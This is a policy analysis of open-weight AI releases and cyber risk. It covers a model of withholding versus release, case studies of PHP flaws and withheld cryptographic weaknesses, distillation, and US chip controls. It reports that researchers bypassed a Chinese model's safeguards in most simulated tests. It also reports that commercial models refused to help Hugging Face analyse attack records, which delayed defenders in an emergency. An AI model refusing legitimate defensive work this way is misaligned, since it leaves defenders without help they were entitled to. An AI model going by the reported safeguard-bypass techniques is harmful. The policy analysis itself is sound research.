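Take the threat that criminals use K3.1 Pro to break into company networks. They could already hire hackers, try to trick hosted models or download other open-weight models, one of which, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash, scored 85.7 percent on Moonshot's test. Existing defences include software updates, network monitoring and, for hosted models only, closing an attacker's account. The evidence of added risk depends on which older model serves as the baseline:

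| Version of K3.1 Pro | Score on Moonshot's test | Compared with K3 | Compared with V4.1-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| As released | 81.0% | +47.7 points | −4.7 points |
| Without the filtering | 90.5% | +57.2 points | +4.8 points |

Compared with V4.1-Flash, the released version adds nothing on this test, while the unfiltered one would have set a new high for open-weight models. Britain's tests suggest that the released version does add capability, since no earlier open-weight model had matched Mythos 5 at attacking whole networks. Companies can use K3.1 Pro to search their own systems for flaws, but repairs are slow, as the results of Anthropic's Glasswing project show. These findings are uncertain mainly because Moonshot designed and ran its own test, and because simulated networks only partly resemble real ones. On balance, the release probably added some risk of attacks on poorly defended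 networks, and less risk from the discovery of individual flaws.

The framework requires people who warn about a model to say what it changes. Its weakness is that each release raises the baseline for the next. K3 was the best open-weight model for hacking that the two institutes had tested by July 2026, and by late October two others had more than doubled its score on Moonshot's test. If every developer compares its model only with the latest rival, each step can look harmless while the total risk grows quickly. A developer should therefore also ask whether defenders could cope with the abilities it is about to publish, even if someone else has already published something similar.

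### How openness can improve safety

Supporters of open weights argue that they let outsiders do safety research that is impossible through a company's interface. The research company Goodfire, for example, traced a model's loss of safety to individual training examples and tested ways to correct it. But this work relied on Ai2's full release of its later-stage training data and code, which most open-weight developers do not provide. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier labs to release small "analog" versions of their models, arguing that safety methods found on small models reliably carry over to large ones. Researchers would then get much of the benefit of open weights at little risk, unless the dangerous behaviour appears only in large models.

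Openness also makes it easier to check a developer's claims. CAISI ran DeepSeek V4 Pro on rented chips and included some tests that DeepSeek had never seen. In DeepSeek's own results, the model matched American models that were about two months old, but CAISI found that it performed like GPT-5, which was eight months old. CAISI also found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was heavily censored in Chinese but relatively uncensored in English, Spanish and Arabic. By contrast, when the two institutes assessed K3 before its weights were due to be released, they ran only selected tests because of how the model was hosted.

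Privacy is another advantage, because a supplier that never receives a hospital's records cannot lose them in a break-in.

Gomes emphasises the concentration of power. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those have the graphics chips that AI needs. Most other countries can have a capable model under their own control only if someone else publishes the weights. Gomes also argues that restrictions push people towards unsupervised tools. In a survey he cites, 69 percent of organisations suspected or had evidence that employees used forbidden AI tools. This shows that people evade restrictions, but not that the evasion does more harm than an open release would.

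Anthropic, which opposes a ban on open-weight models, disputed part of the case for open weights in July 2026. It doubted that they necessarily make safeguards easier to develop or help defenders more than attackers, and said that testing should settle such questions for each model. The case for openness is most convincing for models without seriously dangerous abilities. Researchers can learn a lot from a model somewhat behind the frontier, and smaller countries can do most of their work with one. The case is weaker for the first open-weight model with a new dangerous ability, because no one can undo the release if the tests were wrong.

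### Testing before release in different countries

How carefully developers test depends more on the company than on its country:

| Developer | Release | Testing the developer made public |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (United States) | gpt-oss, August 2025 | Trained the model for misuse and compared it with other models |
| Meta (United States) | Llama 4, April 2025 | No assessment against its own safety framework |
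| Mistral (France) | Models up to July 2025 | A framework for screening inputs, without further tests of dangerous abilities |
| DeepSeek and Alibaba (China) | Models released soon after gpt-oss | Nothing comparable to OpenAI's tests |
| Moonshot (China) | Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | Compared hacking skills with and without filtering |

The entries for Meta and Mistral come from Özcan and colleagues, who also compared the rules in force in mid-2025. The European Union's voluntary code of practice advised developers of both open and closed models to take safety measures before release. China's 2023 rules also applied to both, but dealt mainly with content, intellectual property and users' rights. The United States had no binding rules for open-weight models.

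Moonshot offers its models on its own servers before it publishes the weights, which leaves a short period for outside tests. It launched K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. The British and American institutes published their assessment on 23 July. For K3.1 Pro, the company allowed 12 days between the launch and its deadline for the weights. If a test goes badly during this period, the developer can still change the model or keep the weights private. Once the weights are published, a bad result can only serve as a warning, because anyone may already have the model.

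## Whether withholding a model delays attackers or defenders

Keeping a model's weights private delays only people who can't get a comparable model another way. A foreign intelligence service could steal the weights, train its own model on the restricted model's outputs, or wait for a rival developer to publish something similar, while a volunteer who maintains a small piece of software can usually only wait. If attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, a restriction meant to protect defenders can leave them further behind.

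*Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this worry mathematically. The model adds time to the idea of marginal risk, because a substitute that attackers will have next year is worth less to them than one they have today.

### Four policies and three groups

In Commey's model, a developer has finished an AI model that is useful for both attack and defence, and chooses one of four policies:

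- controlled access, in which the developer hosts the model and decides who may use it
- defender-first release, in which selected defenders get the model early and the developer publishes the weights after a fixed period
- immediate release of the weights with safeguards
- immediate release of the weights with minimal restrictions

The decision to withhold or release a model affects three groups. Sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, have the means to look for substitutes. Opportunists have little skill or money and attack mainly when the tools are easy to get. Defenders are the many software maintainers, companies and public bodies that could use the model to protect themselves and others.

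Under controlled access, sophisticated attackers and defenders each find an adequate substitute at a random time. If a group finds one at a rate of λ per year, its average wait is 1/λ years, and the chance that it still has no substitute after t years is e^(−λt), where e is about 2.718. The rates of separate routes add up, so if attackers could steal a model at a rate of 0.25 a year and get a foreign one at a rate of 0.70, their total rate would be 0.95.

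Commey assumes rates of 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 a year for defenders, which mean average waits of about 13 and 17 months. These rates are illustrative, not measured.

### Who waits longer

To compare the two groups over the long run, Commey gives early access more weight than later access, using a discount rate of 0.35 a year. The weighted share of the future in which a group has a substitute is then

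λ / (λ + 0.35)

The fraction is 73 percent for sophisticated attackers and 67 percent for defenders. It always grows with λ, so a restriction gives sophisticated attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster than defenders. This advantage is an average, and at these rates defenders would still find a substitute first 42 percent of the time.

A government may be more interested in what a release would change by a particular date. Publishing the weights gives everyone the model at once, so it adds capability only where people would otherwise still lack it. If the model is equally useful to everyone, the amount it adds after t years is e^(−λt) of the full capability. After one year, the figures are:

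| Group | Rate of finding a substitute | Chance of having one after a year of restriction | Share of the capability that release adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sophisticated attackers | 0.95 | 61% | 0.39 |
| Defenders | 0.70 | 50% | 0.50 |
| Opportunists | Close to 0 | Close to 0% | Nearly 1 |

Releasing a model therefore helps defenders more than it helps sophisticated attackers, but it most helps opportunistic attackers, who had almost no other way to get the capability.

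The first two rows can easily change places. If attackers' rate were only 0.2 and defenders' were 1.5, release would add 0.82 to attackers and 0.22 to defenders. Attackers can also gain more even when they find substitutes faster than defenders, if the model is much more useful for attack. In one of Commey's examples, attackers find substitutes four times as fast, but the model is five times as useful to them, so release adds 0.68 to attackers and 0.61 to defenders.

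### Why attackers' speed does not settle the question

The choice of policy also depends on what each group does with the capability. In a simple version of the model, release lets sophisticated attackers use the capability for the whole future instead of 73 percent of it, which adds 27 percent of the harm they would do if they had it from the start. Release is worthwhile if its benefits, such as better defence and wider economic gains, exceed this added harm plus the harm from opportunists and any permanent losses.

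If attackers' rate rose to 2, release would add only 15 percent of that harm, compared with 64 percent at a rate of 0.2. Faster attackers therefore strengthen the case for openness, because smaller benefits elsewhere would be enough to justify release. But if the harm from opportunists and permanent losses exceeds those benefits, controlled access is better no matter how fast sophisticated attackers are.

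Withholding a model does not hinder a state that already has an equivalent one, and it may leave defenders without a useful tool. The developer can then justify the restriction only on the grounds that it prevents misuse by others.

Permanent losses are especially hard to estimate. A developer cannot recall published weights, so Commey counts a one-time loss for releasing them, but the analyst has to assume its size. Someone who fears a catastrophe could assume a loss so large that controlled access always appears better than release.

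Commey's main calculation also assumes that safeguards on open weights, though removable, deter 62 percent of opportunistic misuse and reduce the model's value to defenders by 13 percent. The safeguards are worthwhile if the harm they prevent outweighs the defensive work they obstruct.

### How long defenders need

In a defender-first release, early access helps only if defenders finish installing their protection before attackers find a substitute for the model and before the developer publishes the weights. Let μ be the rate at which a selected defender finishes, λ the rate at which attackers find a substitute, and τ the length of the head start in years.

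The chance that a defender finishes at about time t is proportional to μe^(−μt), and the chance that attackers still have no substitute then is e^(−λt). Multiplying the two and adding up the results from the start to time τ gives

chance of success = μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ))

The first part of the formula is the chance that defenders beat attackers if the head start never ends. The second part adjusts this chance for the developer's deadline. With μ = 2, λ = 0.95 and a head start of half a year, the chance that defenders win before the deadline is 0.68 × 0.77, or about 52 percent. The table shows the chance for different speeds.

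| Defenders' average time to install protection | Attackers' average time to find a substitute | Six-month head start | One-year head start | No deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 13 months | 52% | 64% | 68% |
| 3 months | 13 months | 74% | 80% | 81% |
| 6 months | 3 months | 32% | 33% | 33% |
| 2 years | 3 months | 10% | 11% | 11% |

Halving the time defenders need raises the chance from 52 to 74 percent, while doubling the head start raises it only to 64 percent. If attackers are much faster than defenders, extra time helps defenders very little. A developer that wants to help defenders should therefore pay for repairs and testing as well as offer early access.

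The formula describes one typical defender, but a head start could work well for a large bank and do nothing for a hospital that never received the model. Commey recommends tying the length of the head start to results, such as tested repairs and coverage of widely used open-source software, rather than to a date alone.

### How much depends on the assumptions

In Commey's main calculation, defender-first release scores slightly higher than open weights with safeguards. The scores below are negative because the harm exceeds the benefits under every policy. Commey then varied 13 assumptions together in 2,048 combinations and recorded which policy did best in each.

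| Policy | Score in the main calculation | Share of combinations in which it was best |
|---|---|---|
| Defender-first release | −1.07 | 31% |
| Open weights with safeguards | −1.11 | 44% |
| Controlled access | −1.46 | 18% |
| Open weights with minimal restrictions | −1.96 | 7% |

These shares depend on the range of values that Commey allowed for each assumption, so they are not probabilities. Controlled access was best in 8 percent of combinations with narrower ranges and in 32 percent with wider ones, compared with 33 percent for safeguarded open weights with the wider ranges.

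The amount of opportunistic misuse mattered more than attackers' speed. Controlled access won in 2.5 percent of combinations in the lowest quarter of the misuse range and in 38 percent in the highest. Its share fell only from 25 percent in the slowest quarter of the range for attackers' speed to 13 percent in the fastest. The wider benefits of release, such as privacy and competition, also mattered more than attackers' speed.

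The main calculation favours a head start of 1.72 years, but Commey warns against treating this as a recommendation because it is close to the two-year maximum the calculation allowed. It is also far longer than the lag AISI found in cyber skills, where open-weight models trailed closed ones by four to seven months. Nobody has measured how long particular attackers or defenders take to find a substitute, or how many new attackers a release creates. Commey's model is therefore most useful as a list of what a developer needs to find out before claiming that withholding gains time.

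### The balance of attack and defence

Whether a new capability favours attackers depends on how quickly each side can get results from it. In computer security, an attacker may need only one weak point in a system, while the defender has to protect all of it. Devising a possible attack often takes less work than checking that a repair works on every version of a program. But attackers also have to choose a target, break in and avoid detection, and defenders can search their own code before they release it.

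A software maintainer can also write one fix and distribute it to millions of machines, which favours defence if the owners install it. AI that finds flaws quickly could therefore make well-maintained software much safer and neglected software more dangerous.

Limits on access can also hinder defenders. When Hugging Face investigated the July 2026 break-in by OpenAI's models, it had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded attacker actions. Commey recounts that commercial models refused to help because the records contained real attack commands. Hugging Face finished the analysis with GLM-5.2 running on its own machines, which also kept the evidence away from outside companies.

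Here the safeguards on hosted models delayed a defender during an emergency. We can't tell from one incident how often this happens. A developer could also prevent such delays without publishing weights, by giving identified emergency teams special access. Similarly, Gomes thinks that monitored cloud services with subsidised access could keep more people away from unsupervised tools.

### Claude Mythos Preview

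Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview to selected partners on 7 April 2026, saying the software industry needed time to prepare. Willison (2026) agreed in *Anthropic’s Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me*.

Anthropic widened access in stages. According to the unofficial site mythos.one, two related models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, became available on 9 June. Fable 5 passed high-risk requests to an older model, while Mythos 5 had some safeguards lifted for trusted partners. The general public could then use a model of this class without access to all its hacking capabilities.

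The restriction probably delayed attackers who depended on published weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the first open-weight model to match Mythos 5 in Britain's tests, came out in November, about seven months after the first defenders got access. Attackers with more resources may have had something similar earlier, and older models could already find some of the same flaws.

Defenders appear to have made little use of this time. In Garrity's September review, about five months after the restricted release, only 7 percent of the flaws in Anthropic's public ledger were marked as fixed. If defenders had installed protection at the rate in the 52 percent example, they would have been 57 percent done by then. The comparison is rough, because Anthropic's partners found many of the flaws later in that period and the ledger may omit some repairs. But it suggests that slow repairs, more than the length of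 the head start, limited its benefit.

The United States has tried to speed up this work. In July 2026 the White House announced Gold Eagle, a clearing house that checks flaws found with AI, ranks them and sends them to the people who can fix them. The announcement included no figures on how quickly flaws were fixed.

A developer also has commercial reasons to restrict a model. Commey points out that controlled access protects subscription income whether or not it improves security. Publishing weights can be profitable too, for example by weakening a competitor's product, while other people bear the harm from misuse. Neither choice proves that a company has put safety first, so evidence of completed repairs is a better sign of a defender-first release than the developer's stated motive.

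### The PHP flaws

By some estimates, more than 70 percent of websites use the programming language PHP. In October 2026, its maintainers fixed two flaws that could let an outsider run code on a server without logging in. They had shared the details with only a limited group while they prepared the fix. A defender-first release works the same way, but it restricts access to an AI model rather than to the details of flaws.

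The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026) reports that a developer noticed the first signs of the more serious flaw in 2024. Nobody knew how to exploit it then. The security team could not agree on a fix that would not cause other problems, and work repeatedly stalled for months.

On 11 August 2026 a researcher at the security firm Calif reported a way to exploit it. OpenAI independently reported the same underlying fault that day. Two weeks later the security company Wiz reported another way to exploit it. The repair then became the top priority for the foundation's security staff, and the maintainers published it on 21 October, 71 days after the first reports.

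The timing of the reports casts doubt on Commey's assumption that each group finds substitutes independently. Better AI tools can reach many people at about the same time, and Calif was working in a programme run by OpenAI. If several defenders find the same flaw within days of each other, attackers with similar tools may find it soon after.

Information about the flaw leaked before the maintainers were ready. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack working, and that copies circulated even after Calif deleted it. According to the foundation, the software company Chainguard, which had received the repair in advance, then published it before the official release. An attacker could find the flaw by comparing the repaired program with the old one.

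Commey's formula leaves out leaks by the selected defenders. Suppose each recipient of a secret has an independent 1 percent chance of leaking it. The chance of at least one leak is 10 percent with 10 recipients, 39 percent with 50 and 87 percent with 200. More recipients can protect more systems, but they make a long head start harder to maintain.

Some attackers may have known about the flaws before the leak became public on 20 October. *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (Arghire, 2026) reports attempted attacks from 17 October. The foundation identified no working attack code among the examples that circulated on the evening of the 20th.

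Successful attacks followed within days of the repair. Greig (2026) reports in *Limited reports of PHP bug exploitation emerge* that the security company Dream found 24 compromised firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) and dated most of the attacks to 23 and 24 October. The attacker had narrowed a list of about 19,000 firewalls to 240 targets. Two of the compromised devices appeared to belong to an environment connected to the US government.

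Dream attributed the attacks to a Chinese group, partly because the attacker used the Chinese language and the Chinese models DeepSeek and Kimi. The models are weak evidence of nationality, since people in any country can use them. Dream also found that the attacker had installed Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. The attacker evidently had access to both American and Chinese AI, so withholding one model might not have delayed the attacks much.

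Most websites escaped the first attacks. *PHP2Shell Attacks Root Palo Alto Firewalls but Fail Against WordPress* (Arghire, 2026) reported that no site running WordPress, the most widely used website software written in PHP, had been compromised by 30 October. Attackers generally had to adapt the method to each kind of system, which gave owners time to install the fix. But the security group Cisco Talos estimated that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive it. Secrecy protected defenders while the maintainers worked on the fix. Afterwards, defenders' safety depended on how quickly they updated.

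### The withheld cryptographic weaknesses

On 5 December 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet while testing unreleased models. In a joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that the flaws lay in the underlying mathematics and were not an immediate threat to the public. They had told the US government first and did not name the affected algorithms. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic say cryptography flaws 'have always existed'* that the companies will not publish their methods.

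Withholding the methods hinders defenders less here than it would have hindered PHP's maintainers, who had to understand the flaw to repair it. Organisations can already remedy the cryptographic weaknesses by switching to post-quantum cryptography, a set of newer standards that rely on different mathematics and were designed to resist quantum computers. They do not need to know what is wrong with the old algorithms to switch, whereas an attacker would gain a great deal from the details.

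Secrecy makes it harder to judge how urgent the switch is. The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found* (2026) cites two official notices from 2 December. In one, the National Security Agency (NSA), which protects sensitive US government networks and also gathers foreign intelligence, called the discoveries "a significant threat" to systems protecting sensitive information. In the other, a joint statement, the NSA and two other agencies found no immediate and widespread threat. Both assessments can be true if the danger is serious but some way off, but outsiders cannot check whether it is.

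Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish switching their own systems in the first half of 2027, instead of several years from now. If attackers found such weaknesses at Commey's illustrative rate of 0.95 a year, they would have a 42 percent chance of finding one by the end of June. The true rate could be much lower or higher. The two companies made such discoveries separately, which suggests that others could too, and the companies warned that "American labs are not the only research labs". If the weaknesses affect encryption, switching would not protect messages that someone has already copied and stored.

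The New York Times reported in early December that the NSA had asked both companies to pause their cryptography research and to limit further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies' joint statement announced no pause. A pause would mean fewer dangerous secrets to steal or leak while organisations are still switching, but it would also leave more of the knowledge with an agency that may want to use it for spying.

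The cryptographer and Turing Award winner Shafi Goldwasser argued that week for careful disclosure but against slowing research. In her essay *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography, not less*, she wrote that nobody can assume discoveries will stay inside one country or a few labs. In Commey's terms, an American pause would slow defenders without necessarily slowing foreign attackers. It would slow those attackers only if they rely on stolen or leaked American work.

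Goldwasser's argument for continued research is persuasive, and it does not require the companies to publish everything they find. They can keep looking for weaknesses, tell the people who maintain the affected systems and hold back the methods until most users have switched. Deciding when to publish is difficult because independent cryptographers cannot test a claim without seeing its details.

### Why biology may be different

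A good software fix can reach millions of computers in days, as the PHP update did for owners who installed it promptly, but biological defence is slower. In Anthropic's July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Amodei argued that a sufficiently capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a pandemic weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take several years even in the best case. His example of defence was Operation Warp Speed, the US programme that accelerated the development and delivery of COVID-19 vaccines.

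Under the defender-first formula, if defenders needed three years on average and attackers 13 months, a six-month head start would succeed only 12 percent of the time. Even with no deadline, the chance would be 26 percent. A few months of early access would be nearly useless unless defenders had already done most of the work.

Withholding could also be more effective in biology. Most of the added danger may come from people who could not get similar help elsewhere, and a restriction delays those people the longest. Fewer defenders would need the model's most dangerous abilities, and a developer could vet a few hundred vaccine and public-health laboratories far more easily than every software maintainer in the world.

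Amodei raised this imbalance only as a possibility. An attacker would still need laboratory skill, equipment and the right materials, and a model that answers questions well may not make up for a lack of them. Some defences, such as better ventilation and checks on orders for synthetic DNA, could be in place before an attack and would work against many different viruses. Each shortens the time defenders need after a dangerous model appears.

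The case for controlled access would be much stronger for a model that gave substantial help with a biological weapon than for one that finds software flaws. However, the restriction might have to last for years, and it would protect people only until another developer published an equivalent model.

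## Chip controls, distillation and what a lead is worth

A developer that withholds a dangerous model, or stops work on a new one, gains time only until a rival catches up. The length of the American lead over China therefore matters to safety as well as to trade and defence. The US government has tried to extend that lead by keeping advanced chips from Chinese labs and, since 2026, by trying to stop those labs from training on the outputs of American models.

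### How to measure a lead

Analysts usually estimate a lead by taking the follower's best model, looking back for the leader's first model that did equally well, and counting the time between them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, did this with an index that puts models of different ages on one scale. On 3 December 2026, Claude Fable 5.2 led with 368 points. Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open-weight model, had 337, a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier, so the lead was about three months. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

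The lag depends on which dates the analyst uses. K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November, and the lag then grew by a day every day because the model's score stayed the same. But Moonshot had been selling access since 23 October, as Willison (2026) noted in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, and the lag on that day was 52 days. The November date matters for judging what criminals can download, and the October date for judging how far apart the two countries are.

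Cybersecurity gives a longer lag. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, found that the best open-weight model was where closed models had been six to seven months earlier. That model was GLM-5.3, from the Chinese company Z.ai. Other estimates from 2026 vary widely:

| Date | Follower | What the tests covered | Lag |
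|---|---|---|---|
| May | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Five fields, including some unpublished tests | 8 months |
| May | Best open-weight models since January | General ability | 4 months on average |
| July | GLM-5.2 | Cyber skills | 4 to 7 months |
| July | Kimi K3 | General ability, tests weighted by difficulty | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| July | Kimi K3 | Mostly agent and coding tasks | 1.2 to 1.6 months |

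### Benchmarks and hidden models

Both figures for K3 come from *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026), in which a blogger compares two popular indexes. Agent tasks and short coding problems made up 58 percent of the score in the index that put K3 only weeks behind, and K3 was especially good at coding.

Developers can also tune a model to tests they have seen. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, put open models four to six months behind on public tests and eight to ten months behind on private ones. This helps explain why CAISI found DeepSeek V4 Pro eight months behind when the company's own results implied two months.

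A lag in months can also hide how much better the leading model is. CAISI assumes that a model's chance of completing a task depends on the difference between the model's ability, θ, and the task's difficulty, δ:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − δ)))

CAISI then converts ability to a scale on which 400 extra points multiply the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 scored 1,260 and DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800. The 460-point difference multiplies the odds by about 14, so DeepSeek V4 Pro would succeed about 7 percent of the time on a task that GPT-5.5 completes half the time.

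None of these methods counts models that a company has not released. Anthropic's staff had a version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, six weeks before the company announced it. Chinese labs may have unreleased models too. Comparisons limited to open weights also miss any better closed Chinese model. The true lead could therefore be longer or shorter than the published figures.

### From chips to models

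US export controls cover the most powerful AI chips and much of the equipment that China would need to make its own. *2028* (2026), a policy paper by Anthropic, argues for tightening them. It says that Chinese chipmakers lack extreme ultraviolet machines, which print the finest circuits, and cannot make enough high-bandwidth memory, which supplies a processor with data. It also cites a forecast that Huawei's chips will provide 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's in 2026 and 2 percent in 2027. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that 72 percent of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 percent to China.

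Nvidia's H200, a powerful chip but no longer the company's best, is a partial exception. In December 2025 President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell it to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge licence applications for such chips case by case instead of refusing them by default.

Some restricted chips reach China illegally. Federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker Supermicro and two others with diverting $2.5 billion worth of servers to China. According to The Decoder, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios has alleged that Moonshot had access to Nvidia's GB300s, which are also restricted.

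Chinese companies could also rent the chips abroad. US export law covered the sale of a chip but not its use over the internet, so a lab in Beijing could legally train a model on restricted chips in another country. Anthropic cites a Financial Times report that Alibaba and ByteDance trained their flagship models this way in Southeast Asia. The House of Representatives voted 369 to 22 in January 2026 to close this gap, but by May the Senate had not passed the bill.

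The Commerce Department restricted the practice with a rule that took effect on 19 November. Its export-control bureau said the rule should stop companies from using foreign data centres to get around limits on chip exports (BIS, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains that the rule applies to the chips rather than the rental contract. Advanced chips need a licence if a data centre uses them to provide "significant" computing power to a company with its headquarters or ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule therefore treats a Singaporean subsidiary of Alibaba as Chinese.

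The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where BIS sees a risk that buyers will pass them on. Buyers with an American parent company are exempt. How well the rule works will depend partly on what BIS considers "significant", since a lab might split its work among many small suppliers.

If the rule leaves a Chinese lab with fewer chips, the lab may release new models less often, which would increase its average lag. Suppose a lab is two months behind at each release. If it releases a model every six months, it is on average 2 + 6/2 = 5 months behind. If it releases one every 12 months, the average is 2 + 12/2 = 8 months. China's overall lag would grow less if other Chinese labs released models in between, but they may depend on rented chips too.

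### Distillation

A lab short of chips can save some computation by learning from a stronger model. It sends that model a large number of questions, records the answers and trains its own model, the student, to produce similar ones. The student learns from worked solutions that it would otherwise have to find by trial and error, which takes a lot of computing power. The lab can also use the stronger model to grade the student's answers.

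DeepSeek has shown how well distillation can work by training smaller versions of Alibaba's Qwen on the output of its R1 model. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) reports that R1 scored 80 percent on a mathematics competition, while the distilled model with 32 billion weights scored 73 percent and the one with 1.5 billion scored 29 percent. About 4 billion tokens of R1's output are enough for this kind of training.

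In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude without permission. It said they had used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges. Epoch AI estimates that MiniMax alone may have collected 100 billion tokens, 25 times the amount needed to distil R1.

A White House memo in April accused foreign companies, mainly Chinese ones, of copying American models on an industrial scale. China denied the accusation. In July Kratsios alleged that Moonshot had trained Kimi K3 on the best outputs of Anthropic's Fable.

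Anthropic calls such distillation industrial espionage but also wants Congress to clarify that it is illegal, which suggests that current law leaves some doubt. The fake accounts are easier to condemn than the training method, which American developers routinely use on their own models.

### How much distillation explains

Epoch AI roughly estimates that distillation lets a lab reach similar broad abilities with several times less computing power, but probably not ten times less. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Z.ai combined, so distillation could make up for part of the Chinese labs' disadvantage.

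A simple calculation turns this saving into months. Let G be the leader's advantage in computing power and g the yearly growth in what leading labs can achieve, counting both extra chips and better methods. Then

lag in months = 12 × log G / log g

Suppose G and g are both 10, so the follower is 12 months behind. If distillation triples the follower's effective computing power, the effective gap falls to 3.3 and the lag to 6.3 months. If distillation saves only a third of the computing power, the lag is 9.9 months. Distillation could explain nearly six months of catching up or only two, and nobody outside the Chinese labs has the data to tell which is closer.

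The newsletter Interconnects argues that distillation contributed little, if anything, to K3, and credits Moonshot's skill in improving its data, algorithms and training tasks. The release dates support this view, because Fable 5 came out only 37 days before K3 and Moonshot could have used its answers only late in training. However, Moonshot could have used older Claude models earlier.

The Decoder reads K3's weak hacking skills as evidence of distillation. Anthropic's filters block advanced requests for attack code, so a model trained on Claude's answers would learn general programming but little about hacking. But K3.1 Pro, launched three months later, matched Mythos 5 in Britain's simulated network attacks. Moonshot either taught the model these skills itself or got them as a by-product of better general programming. Blocking hacking requests therefore did not keep hacking skills out of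 Chinese models for long.

Scaling01 found that Chinese labs have improved faster than American ones on one index since around August to October 2025, when distillation may have increased. But catching up is easier than making a discovery first, and labs can train for well-known tests. On a broader index, scaling01's trends did not show China catching up.

Distillation alone can't make a lab's model better than the one it learns from. But it makes closed models a less reliable way to keep AI abilities from spreading abroad, because rivals can train on any answer a developer sells. Limiting a model to selected customers protects it better, though it gives up the broad access that paying users and other countries want.

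### Anthropic's case for a long lead

The argument that a lead improves safety consists of four claims: chip controls lengthen the lead, the leader can then slow down without being overtaken, it will use that time for safety, and a rival that is far behind will be more willing to agree to limits.

Anthropic's paper presents two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States blocks chip smuggling, rented computing and distillation, and its models are 12 to 24 months ahead of China's. This lead gives democracies time to set rules for AI and more influence over Chinese safety practices. In the other, China is only a few months behind. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without enough testing, and governments hesitate to regulate.

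The paper also assumes that American labs are more careful than Chinese ones. It notes that, as of 2025, only 3 of 13 leading Chinese labs had published any safety test results. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai and would profit from tighter controls. But government tests have also found weak safeguards in Chinese models. For example, CAISI found that GLM-5.2 blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models did.

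### Whether controls lengthen the lead

Chip controls have made computing power scarce in China. Anthropic cites Chinese executives who call the shortage a main constraint and blame the controls for it. Epoch AI reports that Tang Jie, the head of Z.ai, said the gap between American and Chinese AI may be widening.

Measurements of the models do not yet show this. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about three months in October 2025, and Epoch AI (2026) found a lag of four months for the period since January. In cyber skills, UK AISI measured a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025 and four to seven months in July 2026, and has since judged that the lag has broadly held. The lead might have been even shorter without chip controls, and leaks may have weakened those controls. Even so, a lead of 12 to 24 months would be a sharp change from recent experience.

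One objection to chip controls is that they push China to build its own chip industry. Anthropic replies that Beijing launched its main chip programmes years before the controls and still cannot make enough advanced chips. Huawei's output is falling as a share of Nvidia's, but this supports Anthropic's reply less than it seems to, because Nvidia is growing so fast. Bogaart and colleagues report that new AI computing capacity is growing 2.5-fold a year worldwide. If Nvidia's output grew at that rate, Huawei's could rise by 25 percent in a year while its share halved. Epoch AI thinks the gap is unlikely to narrow much over two or three years but is less sure about the longer term. Controls may therefore gain time now and make a later Chinese industry less dependent on American suppliers.

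### Whether the leader can slow down

How long a leader can safely pause depends on how long its rival will take to reach the leader's current level, which a backward-looking lag does not measure. In July, scaling01 put K3 about five months behind but predicted from past trends that a Chinese model would match Mythos Preview only in March 2027, 11 months after Mythos Preview was announced. The forward-looking lag was longer because Mythos Preview was a large jump in capability.

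Chinese labs appear to have moved faster than that. Fasano and colleagues reported in September that GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks on its own, an ability Anthropic had announced in Mythos Preview five months earlier. In October K3.1 Pro matched Fable 5.1 on Raschka's index, and scaling01 had already rated the older Fable 5 about equal to Mythos Preview. An American pause would therefore probably have to end within months, even if it left Chinese labs without new models to distil.

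A national lead over China also doesn't protect American labs from each other. Scaling01 found OpenAI and Anthropic on nearly the same path on one index, so either could fall behind the other long before a Chinese lab overtook both. Even with a two-year lead over China, American labs would still face competitive pressure from each other unless they had a common rule.

### What developers do with a lead

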